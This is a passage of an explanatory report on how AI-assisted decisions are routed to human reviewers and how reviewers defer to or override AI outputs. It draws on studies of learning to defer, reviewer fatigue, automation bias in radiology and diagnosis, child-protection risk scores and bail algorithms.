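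A larger service has many reviewers with different strengths, and new ones keep joining. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, trained one model for a whole group. It summarises a person's strengths and weaknesses from a few past answers, predicts how that person would do on other cases, and uses those predictions as training data for the router. With about 50 answers from each reviewer, the system performed almost as well as one trained on complete records, and it also worked for reviewers absent from the training data.

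However, these reviewers were simulated and much more predictable than clinicians. In the main tests on the photographs, each was always right about eight of the ten kinds of image and always wrong about the other two. Ramgolam and colleagues warn that inconsistent answers among the first few could seriously harm the results. Routing could also lower scores when the reviewers were weak. When they knew only two kinds of image, the full system scored 3.6 percentage points below the model alone, and a router that ignored differences between reviewers scored 11.8 points below it.

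The clinic would learn much less about a real clinician from 50 answers. If 5% of adults are depressed, a random sample of 50 would include only two or three who are, too few to show how often the clinician misses depression. The overall error rate would also be uncertain, since eight mistakes in 50 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 29%. That range is wide enough to reverse the decision in the second of the three worked cases. A small clinic would therefore do better to estimate error rates for its clinicians as a group and for a few broad types of case.

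### The queue can change the reviewer

Learning to defer usually assumes that a reviewer's accuracy on a case does not depend on which other cases the router sends. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues tested this assumption in *Too Much of the Same* (2026). They first trained three kinds of router on chest X-rays, of which only 3.2% showed a collapsed lung. When the routers passed on about 10% of all X-rays, they passed on 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung.

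Up to a point, a router should send people more of the rare cases that a model finds hard. Doing so need not fill the queue mostly with one class. If 3.2% of new X-rays showed a collapsed lung, those X-rays would make up only 12% to 16% of the queue. But when the researchers removed most examples of one class from a set of galaxy photographs before training, that class made up about 90% of the cases that two of the three routers passed to people.

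They then asked 226 people recruited online to classify 150 galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Everyone saw images that a router had passed on, but the mix varied. People who saw equal numbers of each type classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly, compared with 62% for people who saw 90% smooth galaxies. Likewise, people were less accurate on galaxies that were not smooth when those made up most of the queue.

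The opposite often happens in mammography and airport security, where people tend to miss whatever is rare. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that their participants expected a more even mix, so after a long run of "smooth" they may have felt that the next galaxy should be different. In the lopsided queues, participants who changed their answer after a long run were more likely to be wrong. That analysis was exploratory, and the participants were amateurs who received no feedback, so experienced clinicians might behave differently.

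A change of this size could still undo the benefit of routing. Suppose the model misclassifies 33% of smooth galaxies. A router that uses reviewers' 28% error rate from the balanced group would send them these galaxies, even with a penalty of 0.02 per review. If this fills the queue with smooth galaxies, reviewers will misclassify 38% of them, and leaving them to the model would have been better. To avoid this, a service can measure reviewers' accuracy on the mix of cases the router sends them. Pesenti and colleagues also suggest telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven, though they did not test whether this helps.

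### Reviewers who change during the day

Reviewers' accuracy can also change while the mix of cases stays the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. A rule that uses the reviewer's average error will send them too few cases when they are more accurate and too many when they are less accurate. In the second worked case, the reviewer's error was 0.10 and the model's was 0.20. If the reviewer's error rose to 0.19 by late morning, the cost of review would mean the case should go to the model.

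Mou and colleagues built routers that account for the time and, in one version, for whether the reviewer's recent answers were right. They tested the routers on photographs, using simulated reviewers whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. Accounting for time raised the system's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.8% for the annotator whose accuracy fell most sharply, and by about 2 points and 1 point for the other two. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, though the smallest could have been due to chance.

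On chest X-rays, the chance that the system ranked an X-ray with a given abnormality above one without it rose from 79% to 84%. But the reviewer was again simulated, and the researchers exaggerated the daily decline to make the methods easier to compare, so a hospital should not expect a gain of that size.

Most of the benefit on photographs came from learning reviewers' usual pattern over a session. Withholding all feedback on the reviewers' answers lowered accuracy by less than half a point. Feedback mattered more when a reviewer departed from the usual pattern, but the router gets feedback only on cases it sends to a reviewer. If it stops using a tired reviewer, it will not detect when that person recovers unless it still sends them an occasional case.

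Such a system also keeps a running record of each employee's mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that managers could use the record to monitor staff, and say it should be used only for routing. They also want reviewers to be able to override the model, since a router that wrongly rates someone as unreliable will send more of the work to the AI.

Fatigue complicates the rule further. Each case sent to a reviewer makes that person more tired for the next one, so the rule should count the resulting errors against review. Suppose one extra case raises the chance of error by 0.005 on each of the next 20. In the second worked case, this adds 0.10 to the reviewer's total, raising it from 0.12 to 0.22, so the model should now keep a case that should have gone to a fresh reviewer.

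Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a router to plan a whole session. Its decisions depend on the current case and how many cases the reviewer has already handled. It was trained to maximise correct answers overall while keeping the reviewer's share within set limits. The simulated reviewers improved as they warmed up and then declined. In one test with 200 images per session, they peaked after 5 to 20 cases and declined fastest after 50 to 100. Across four sets of images, the router generally beat methods that ignored fatigue, whatever share of cases it sent to the reviewer.

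The test demonstrates the principle well but is weak evidence of how much a real service would gain. The researchers chose the fatigue curves, which in that test fell to an accuracy of 40% to 50%, and the simulated reviewers could not recover during a session, whereas a real clinician can take a break. The clinic could limit the number of calls per shift much more easily than it could introduce a router that accounts for fatigue.

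### When confidence is a poor guide

A service without good data on its reviewers may have to route cases by the model's confidence. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, explains when this makes the model's remaining answers more accurate. Raising the confidence threshold never lowers their accuracy, provided that the answers above any band of confidence are, on average, at least as accurate as those within it. If this condition fails for any band, raising the threshold will at some point make the remaining answers less accurate.

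Suppose a model is highly confident about 100 patients with long records and right about 80 of them. It is less confident about 100 patients with short records, but right about 90. If the service sends the second group to a person, the model's accuracy falls from 85% across all 200 patients to 80% on those it still handles.

Doku argues that confidence usually works when the problem is missing data and often fails when the world has changed. He tested this on predictions of how people would rate films, measuring confidence by the number of earlier ratings. For new users, the average error fell steadily, from 1.057 to 1.012, as the system withheld up to a quarter of its predictions. When the system had to predict later ratings from earlier ones, the error behaved differently:

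| Share of predictions withheld | Error on the rest |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.027 |
| 10% | 1.021 |
| 15% | 1.028 |
| 25% | 1.035 |

A long history of ratings helps little if someone's taste has changed. Similarly, a clinic's AI may have ten years of records on a man whose wife left him last week. It could be very confident that he is well when he isn't, even if it correctly assigns low confidence to its assessment of a patient who registered yesterday.

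In Doku's test, adjusting the confidence thresholds to recent data did not solve the problem, because the system still ranked the wrong cases as safe. Training five versions of the model and withholding the predictions on which they disagreed most worked better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001. The evidence that confidence scores become less reliable when conditions change comes mainly from this one set of film ratings. It is a reason for a clinic to test its own system, but it cannot show how that system will perform.

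Even when a model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, using it to route cases may save little labour. Doku also tested a model that assigned 10,000 hospital patients to care pathways. Its accuracy rose steadily with its confidence, from 35% over all patients to 86% for the 8% of patients it was most confident about. To reach nearly 99% accuracy, the hospital would have had to limit the model to fewer than one case in 100.

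Doku's condition covers only the cases the model keeps, but the accuracy of the whole service also depends on what happens to the rest. Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time and sends the fifth of cases where it is least confident to reviewers. If it would have been right on 60% of those, its accuracy on the cases it keeps rises to 91%, which is the figure a vendor would probably advertise. But if the reviewers are right on only 55% of the cases they receive, the accuracy of the whole service falls to 84%. Before the clinic routes cases by confidence, it should group recent cases by the AI's confidence and compare the AI's accuracy with its clinicians' in each group, especially the lowest.

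## When reviewers accept wrong outputs

Even when the right cases reach reviewers, they may accept a wrong output that their own evidence would have led them to reject. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows a wrong output. For example, a clinician might record depression in a grieving man because his score was high. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses something because the output did not mention it. If an AI flags a woman for depression and its summary leaves out an earlier manic episode, the clinician may never ask about mania, and an antidepressant given alone could set off another manic episode.

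A wrong final answer is not always a sign of automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake alone. To measure the bias, researchers need to know what the reviewer would have decided without the AI. Some of the best-known studies lack this comparison.

### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks, and showed them an AI's supposed rating of each one. These ratings were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

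| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists chose the right category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These gaps probably overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because in the comparison readings the AI had suggested the right category. Someone who would have scored 65% with no suggestion could score higher with right suggestions and lower with wrong ones, and the gap is the sum of the two effects.

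In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. But they did not follow the AI's false alarms, and their specificity on healthy scans that it had wrongly marked rose from 21% to 39%.

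One possible reason is that a mark gives the reader something to check, while nothing prompts a second look at an unmarked area. Eye-tracking only modestly supported the idea that readers looked less, since the fixation rate on the missed cancers fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. The study was small, and every reader did the unassisted round first. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the researchers' suggestion that vendors concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false alarms. Dismissing them takes time, though, as readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none.

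Taib and colleagues' result also affects how a service should set its threshold. The readers caught what the AI missed at little more than half their usual rate, so a service can't assume the usual rate even if a reviewer sees every case.

### Physicians with AI training

Training may not eliminate automation bias. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

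Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of them had access to the model's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the answers. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed them, the final choice and sensible next steps.

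| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

About 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the whole unadjusted gap in reasoning scores came from the three altered cases, the physicians scored about 23 points lower on those cases.

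The trial is good evidence that trained physicians do worse with flawed advice than with sound advice. It is weaker evidence of how much deferring to the flawed advice hurt their performance, because both groups had AI and the comparison group received correct recommendations for all six cases. Even a physician who spotted and rejected every planted error would have had less help than one in the comparison group. A physician who spotted one error might also have stopped trusting the correct advice, which would lower their score through under-reliance. A third group with no AI would have helped separate these effects.

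*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the problem without removing it. Warnings may also help, since they raised trained physicians' scores by 7.6 points in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

### Why reviewers defer

Researchers have proposed several causes of automation bias, and have tested some of them much better than others.

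Anchoring has some of the best evidence. Researchers can measure how far a person moves towards advice with a figure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist thinks 40% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the pathologist has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. That is sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the pathologist and reached its estimate independently. Anchoring does harm when the reviewer gives bad advice as much weight as good advice.

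In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathology experts make this kind of estimate for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier one did. The researchers put the rate of automation bias, in which a wrong AI estimate overturned an expert's previously correct one, at about 7%. Some of these reversals may have happened only because people do not always give the same answer twice.

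Reviewers' accuracy can also depend on whether they judge a case before or after seeing the AI's answer. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians to one of these two orders for judging images of skin conditions. When the AI was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they had seen its answer first. This is compatible with Everett and colleagues' finding that physicians did at least as well when they saw the AI's answer first, because the AI in that trial was usually right.

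Rosbach and colleagues also tested time pressure, by limiting the time for half the images. The experts did not overturn correct answers more often when they had to hurry. But they relied more on the AI, and when they went wrong, their estimates were further from the truth. Other experiments on time pressure have had mixed results, so giving reviewers more time may make their errors smaller without making them accept wrong outputs less often.

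Another plausible explanation is that reviewers accept outputs to save effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. That doesn't prove they are avoiding work, because a reviewer who cannot check an answer may reasonably follow a system that is usually right. A clean test would vary the effort needed to check an output while keeping the case and the advice the same.

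Reviewers may also accept wrong outputs because they feel less responsible for a decision that a machine helped to make. Some may defer because they expect deferring to protect them from liability. In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found less automation bias when they held participants accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. This supports the explanation that reviewers feel less responsible but does not establish it, because accountability may simply make people concentrate. Adding a second person is not a reliable remedy. In another experiment, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that an automated aid had failed to detect.

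The newest worry is that language models write so fluently that their mistakes sound right. Xu and colleagues came close to testing this by varying how the AI presented its answer. Some participants saw only a prediction and a confidence score, some also saw a heatmap or similar images, and others read an explanation written by GPT-4V. When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 21.1 percentage points with the written explanation and by 14.6 with only the prediction and confidence score. When the AI was right, the written explanation also helped them most. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

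Physicians did not show the same pattern, but their task was much harder. Without AI, they put the right condition first in only 11.5% of cases, so they had few right answers to lose. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did, but even the physicians deferred strongly if they saw a written explanation before forming their own view. The experiment compared an explanation with no explanation, so it does not show whether the fluency or the content of the text persuaded people.

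An AI's sources can also persuade reviewers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an AI's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and gave a final answer of their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they disagreed with the AI, their response depended heavily on the citations.

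| | Physician thought a citation supported the AI | Physician thought none did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right, physician first wrong: adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, physician first right: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A passage can concern the right disease and drug without proving the answer, and physicians often missed the difference. But the numbers in the bottom row are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random. Already being convinced by the AI's answer may also make a physician more willing to call its sources supportive.

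Some of this deference may have little to do with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. Reviewers might therefore still defer too readily if a clinic replaced its AI with a senior colleague's opinion.

### What planted errors can show

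Real AI errors can be rare, and a study might need thousands of readings to collect enough of them, so researchers often plant errors or select cases that the AI got wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) shows how different the results can be without these methods. Its randomised trial included 5,264 readings of lung samples with AI help.

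| Study | Share of outputs that were wrong | Origin of the errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qazi and colleagues, group with errors | 50% | Planted |
| Taib and colleagues | 47% | Real, but selected |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% | Planted |
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | 17% | Real, but selected |
| Chanda and colleagues | About 13% | Real |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | 2.3% | Real |

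In the lung trial, 120 outputs were wrong, and 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an error. That is 10% of the wrong outputs but only 0.2% of all readings.

The share of cases harmed by errors of commission is the product of three numbers:

share of outputs that are wrong × share of those the reviewer would get right alone × share of those right answers the reviewer gives up

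Chanda and colleagues' study gives a rough idea of the last two steps. In 48 of its 736 decisions (6.5%), the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, so the AI could lead the physician to a wrong answer. Physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of those 48 decisions (35%), or 2.3% of all decisions.

When researchers plant errors in an experiment, they set the first number themselves, so the experiment cannot show how common this harm is in practice. Planting errors may also inflate the second number. Real AI mistakes tend to occur in difficult cases, which the reviewer may get wrong anyway, but a researcher can plant an error in a case that most clinicians would find easy.

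The last number could be higher or lower in practice. Participants who see several blatant errors in an hour may become suspicious, while a clinician who has seen an AI be right 500 times in a row may stop checking. But real clinicians can ask the patient another question, and they know that a mistake will hurt someone. Planted errors are therefore good for comparing conditions, for example to test whether seeing the AI's output first makes deference worse, but poor for estimating how many patients a service will harm.

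In screening, though, a high share of wrong flags is normal. When the invented clinic phones the 700 highest-scoring adults, 320 of them (46%) are not depressed. A clinician who knows this has good reason to doubt each flag, unlike a physician who assumes the advice is usually sound. Among the 9,300 adults who get no call, only 120 (1.3%) are depressed. A reviewer of those cases would see about 77 correct outputs for every wrong one, and could easily learn not to look closely.

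### Psychologists and psychiatrists

There is little direct evidence about mental health clinicians. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) warns that psychologists could make both kinds of error, but it draws mainly on studies of other professions. It also reports that most psychologists have limited understanding of AI tools and have learned about them largely from the media and advertising. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had received 20 hours of training, so there is no obvious reason to expect untrained psychologists to do better.

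In an experiment closer to psychiatric practice, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Recommendations from a supposed machine-learning system did not significantly improve their choices overall, judged against an expert consensus. Wrong recommendations with a brief, easily understood explanation made their choices significantly worse. This fits the later findings about persuasive explanations, but the experiment tested only treatment choices, so it does not show how often a psychiatrist would accept a wrong diagnosis or a wrong estimate of suicide risk.

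Reviewers could defer to AI either more or less often in mental health assessment than in radiology. A psychologist has no scan to check a depression score against, so a wrong score may be hard to refute. But a psychologist who talks to the patient gets evidence that the AI may lack. Someone who only approves an AI's written summary has neither a scan nor that evidence.

### When approval becomes a formality

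Reviewers can also let errors through simply because the work leaves them no time to review. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system at the US health insurer Cigna. It compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis, and flagged mismatches. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

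At that rate, the doctors needed about 100 hours in total, compared with 10,000 if they had spent two minutes on each claim. Cigna disputed the report, saying that the system sped up payment for routine tests and did not use AI. But a doctor cannot judge a claim in just over a second, whether a language model or a list of codes selected it.

In 2023, Cigna customers sued the company in federal court in California, alleging that it had denied claims without the medical review it owed them. In March 2025, the judge allowed part of the case to go ahead without deciding whether the allegations were true.

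A doctor had to sign each denial, but the doctors had so little time for each claim that they could hardly have caught an error, however sceptical they were. Training in automation bias or a better explanation of each output would not have helped, because they needed fewer claims or more hours.

If a clinic gives a psychologist an hour to approve 60 AI-drafted letters, the psychologist has one minute for each, and reading the patient's record alone could take longer. If the psychologist approves all 60, the clinic cannot tell from the approval rate whether the drafts were excellent or the psychologist had no time to find errors.

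### Loss of skill

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that people lose skills they no longer practise. For clinicians who use AI, the main direct evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* appraises. The study covered four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

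| | Before AI arrived | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Those in which doctors found an adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

The drop was 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were already experienced. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period.

The study was not randomised, however, and had no comparison group of centres without AI over the same months. Detection might have fallen because of the season or some other change at the centres. Doctors may also have begun to save the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, in which case fewer of the patients they examined without it would have had any. And if the doctors did get worse, they may have lost a habit of careful looking that would return within weeks, which is less serious than losing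 the ability to recognise an adenoma.

Even if doctors did lose skill by using AI, patients could still benefit overall as long as the AI was nearly always available and kept working well. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. But patients would be worse off when the system was down, and doctors would be less able to notice if it began to miss adenomas.

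*Augmentation or erosion?*, whose author last searched for studies in August 2026, found no other direct evidence that doctors perform worse unaided after using AI. Van Zyl cites an MIT Media Lab experiment in which people who had written essays with an AI assistant wrote worse when it was taken away, and infers that routine use could have lasting effects on psychologists' reasoning, but a study of essay writing is weak evidence for that. In the cancer-diagnosis experiment in *Tool and Trainer?*, by contrast, people who had AI help during training later did slightly better without it than people who had never had it. However, they were learning the task, and AI may help a beginner acquire a skill that an expert would lose by relying on it.

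Such a loss of skill would be harder to detect in a mental health service than in an endoscopy centre, which routinely counts the adenomas its doctors find. The invented clinic has no equivalent count for depression. To find out whether its clinicians were losing skill, it would have to measure how well they assess patients without the AI, both before introducing the system and again later.

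## When reviewers override the output

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject an output that was right. An override is a final decision that differs from the output, such as when a clinician closes the case of an adult the AI flagged. The power to override is often the main reason for having a person in the loop, so it matters how well people use it.

### When an override is right

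The clearest case for overriding a prediction is Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a person will go out for the evening, when the reviewer knows the person has a broken leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to take into account, but a reviewer can easily verify one, and it is enough to reject the prediction.

Most of what a clinician learns is weaker evidence. Suppose the hypothetical clinic's AI gives a man an 80% probability of depression, or odds of 4 to 1. On the phone, he says he filled in the questionnaire just after an operation, when he was sleeping badly and had no appetite. If that explanation is five times as common among flagged adults who are well as among those who are depressed, the odds fall to 4 to 5, or 44%. If a missed case does 19 units of harm and a needless full assessment does 4, the clinician should close the case only if the probability is below 4/(4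 + 19), or about 17%. The explanation would have to be 19 times as common among those who are well as among those who are depressed to bring the probability that low.

Faulty data can also justify an override. If the questionnaire came from another patient with the same name, the score is not evidence about this man. His probability of depression returns to the 5% base rate, adjusted for what he says on the phone. The clinician can discover the mix-up only by checking the answers behind the score.

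### Why overrides often go wrong

People tend to see exceptions where there are none. Suppose an AI is right in 85 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a clinician learns decisive facts that correct two of its mistakes. The clinician also overrides ten other outputs on hunches unrelated to the truth. Eight or nine of those ten were right, so the number of correct decisions falls to about 80. This may be why clinicians in the studies that Grove and Meehl counted so rarely beat the formula, even though they usually had more information.

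People are also inconsistent. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews a well-known study of bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk, and seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. A model trained to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges. It reproduced their habits, including the bad ones, but applied them consistently.

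Vivid events can also distort judgement. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges' decisions after a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, even though the judge had usually not released that person and the case revealed almost nothing about the next defendant. A patient's suicide might similarly lead clinicians to treat every low score as a mistake.

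Algorithm aversion is another cause of overrides. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people discounted an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still did better than the human alternative. But Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises both results. The two findings are compatible if people start out trusting algorithms and lose that trust when they see errors.

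A clinician at the hypothetical clinic would see many errors, because nearly half of the calls are false alarms. The clinician would never hear about the thousands of adults the AI correctly left unflagged, so the AI would seem less accurate than it is. This may help explain why clinicians ignore many suicide-risk alerts. Still, a high override rate does not prove that clinicians are averse to AI advice. To show that, a researcher would have to check whether they accept the same advice from a colleague.

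### Child-protection staff and a faulty score

Some of the best evidence that staff can resist wrong outputs comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving its child-protection hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for reports of possible abuse or neglect, to help them decide whether to send an investigator. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home was 18 or more, the system labelled the investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. But some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the system sometimes displayed the wrong score.

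De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with scores that they recalculated later.

| Reports | Share investigated |
| --- | --- |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | About 30% |
| All reports labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Reports labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

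Staff did not follow the score blindly. Among reports that should have had the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. The investigators' later decisions suggest these were good choices. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

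Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They still investigated 57% of the families wrongly labelled mandatory, and at lower scores they showed little sign of correcting overestimates.

In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from the recalculated score, which could itself be a poor prediction. Some scores differed because the records had changed as the case developed, for example when a different adult became the suspected perpetrator. The recalculated score may include facts learned after the decision, although De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the zeros. Staff may also have judged each report on other evidence, without noticing that a score was wrong.

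The hotline staff had plenty of information that the score didn't reflect. They heard the allegation itself, which might describe a new danger, and they could look up the correct records. The radiologists in Taib and colleagues' study had only the same scans as the AI, and they missed many of the cancers it had left unmarked. The hotline staff had also learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge had earlier raised the same concern about the operators who replace experienced ones.

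*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial in Colorado that included 4,681 children and measured what happened to them. Teams of about five social workers chose which child protection reports to investigate. For randomly selected families, the team could see a score that mostly summarised the family's history with child protection and took no account of the new allegation. The team was free to ignore the score.

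Teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, but children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm also fell by 0.05 standard deviations, though this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Teams that saw the score shifted their investigations towards children who were being harmed, whatever their score, and did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Meeting notes suggest that the score reduced the work of piecing together a family's history, which left the teams more time to consider what had changed.

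Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than a rule that followed the score alone. This estimate is less certain than the fall in injuries because it relies on modelling. Legal and practical constraints ruled out a trial group in which the algorithm decided alone.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Grimon and Mills could use hospital records for every child, whether or not anyone had investigated the family. Most studies of overrides lack such data because the decision determines whose outcome becomes known, which is called the selective labels problem. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would commit a crime before trial only if it releases the defendant.

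Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining 100 defendants. A judge overrides it and releases 50 of them, and the police later rearrest 10. Whether the judge chose well depends on what the other 50 would have done:

| | Judge released the safer half | Judge chose at random | Judge released the riskier half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rearrests among the 50 released (known) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rearrests if the other 50 had gone free (unknown) | 20 | 10 | 5 |

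The court's records look the same in all three cases. An analyst who assumes that the detained defendants would have had the same 20% rearrest rate is also assuming that the judge chose at random, which is what the analysis is supposed to test.

Health care has the same problem because, as *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, a final diagnosis is available only for patients who had the test. Suppose clinicians at the invented clinic phone the 700 highest-scoring adults, close 300 cases and send the other 400 people for a full assessment, which finds that 340 are depressed. The clinic's records would show that 85% of the flags it could check were correct and would show no wrongly closed cases. But if 380 of the 700 are depressed, only 54% of the flags were correct and the clinicians turned away 40 people who needed help.

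If a clinician acts on a suicide-risk flag and the patient survives, the flag may have been a false alarm or the help may have prevented a suicide. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with a similar problem in predicting neurological recovery by asking experts to guess what would have happened under a different decision. Their guesses stand in for the missing outcomes, but this makes human judgement the standard for evaluating the model, which is awkward if the question is whether people judge better than the model.

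The simplest statistical solution is to assume that people with the same recorded facts would have had the same outcomes, whatever the decision. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), exact estimates also require that every kind of case had some chance of either decision. But the assumption fails if reviewers act on facts that are missing from the data and affect the outcome. Without such an assumption, researchers may be able to give only a range.

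### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues narrowed the range by using bail cases from a large mid-Atlantic city that assigned judges effectively at random within a given shift. Differences between judges' results therefore mostly reflected the judges. Suppose judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of similar defendants see misconduct among 11%, 12% and 13% of those they release. Extending the line suggests that a judge who released everyone would see 14%. The researchers repeated this for defendants below different risk scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done alone.

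The method assumes that the line continues to 100% and that judges care only about preventing misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. If a judge detained people for another reason, such as punishment, a poor result would not prove that the judge predicted risk poorly. The law in that city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the assumption about their aims is more reasonable there than for sentencing.

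The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges. Judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a lenient judge would not seem unskilled just for releasing more people. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that the judges' decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges did worse than random release would have, though the margin of error is wide. The version later published in the *Review of Economic Studies* has the same main findings.

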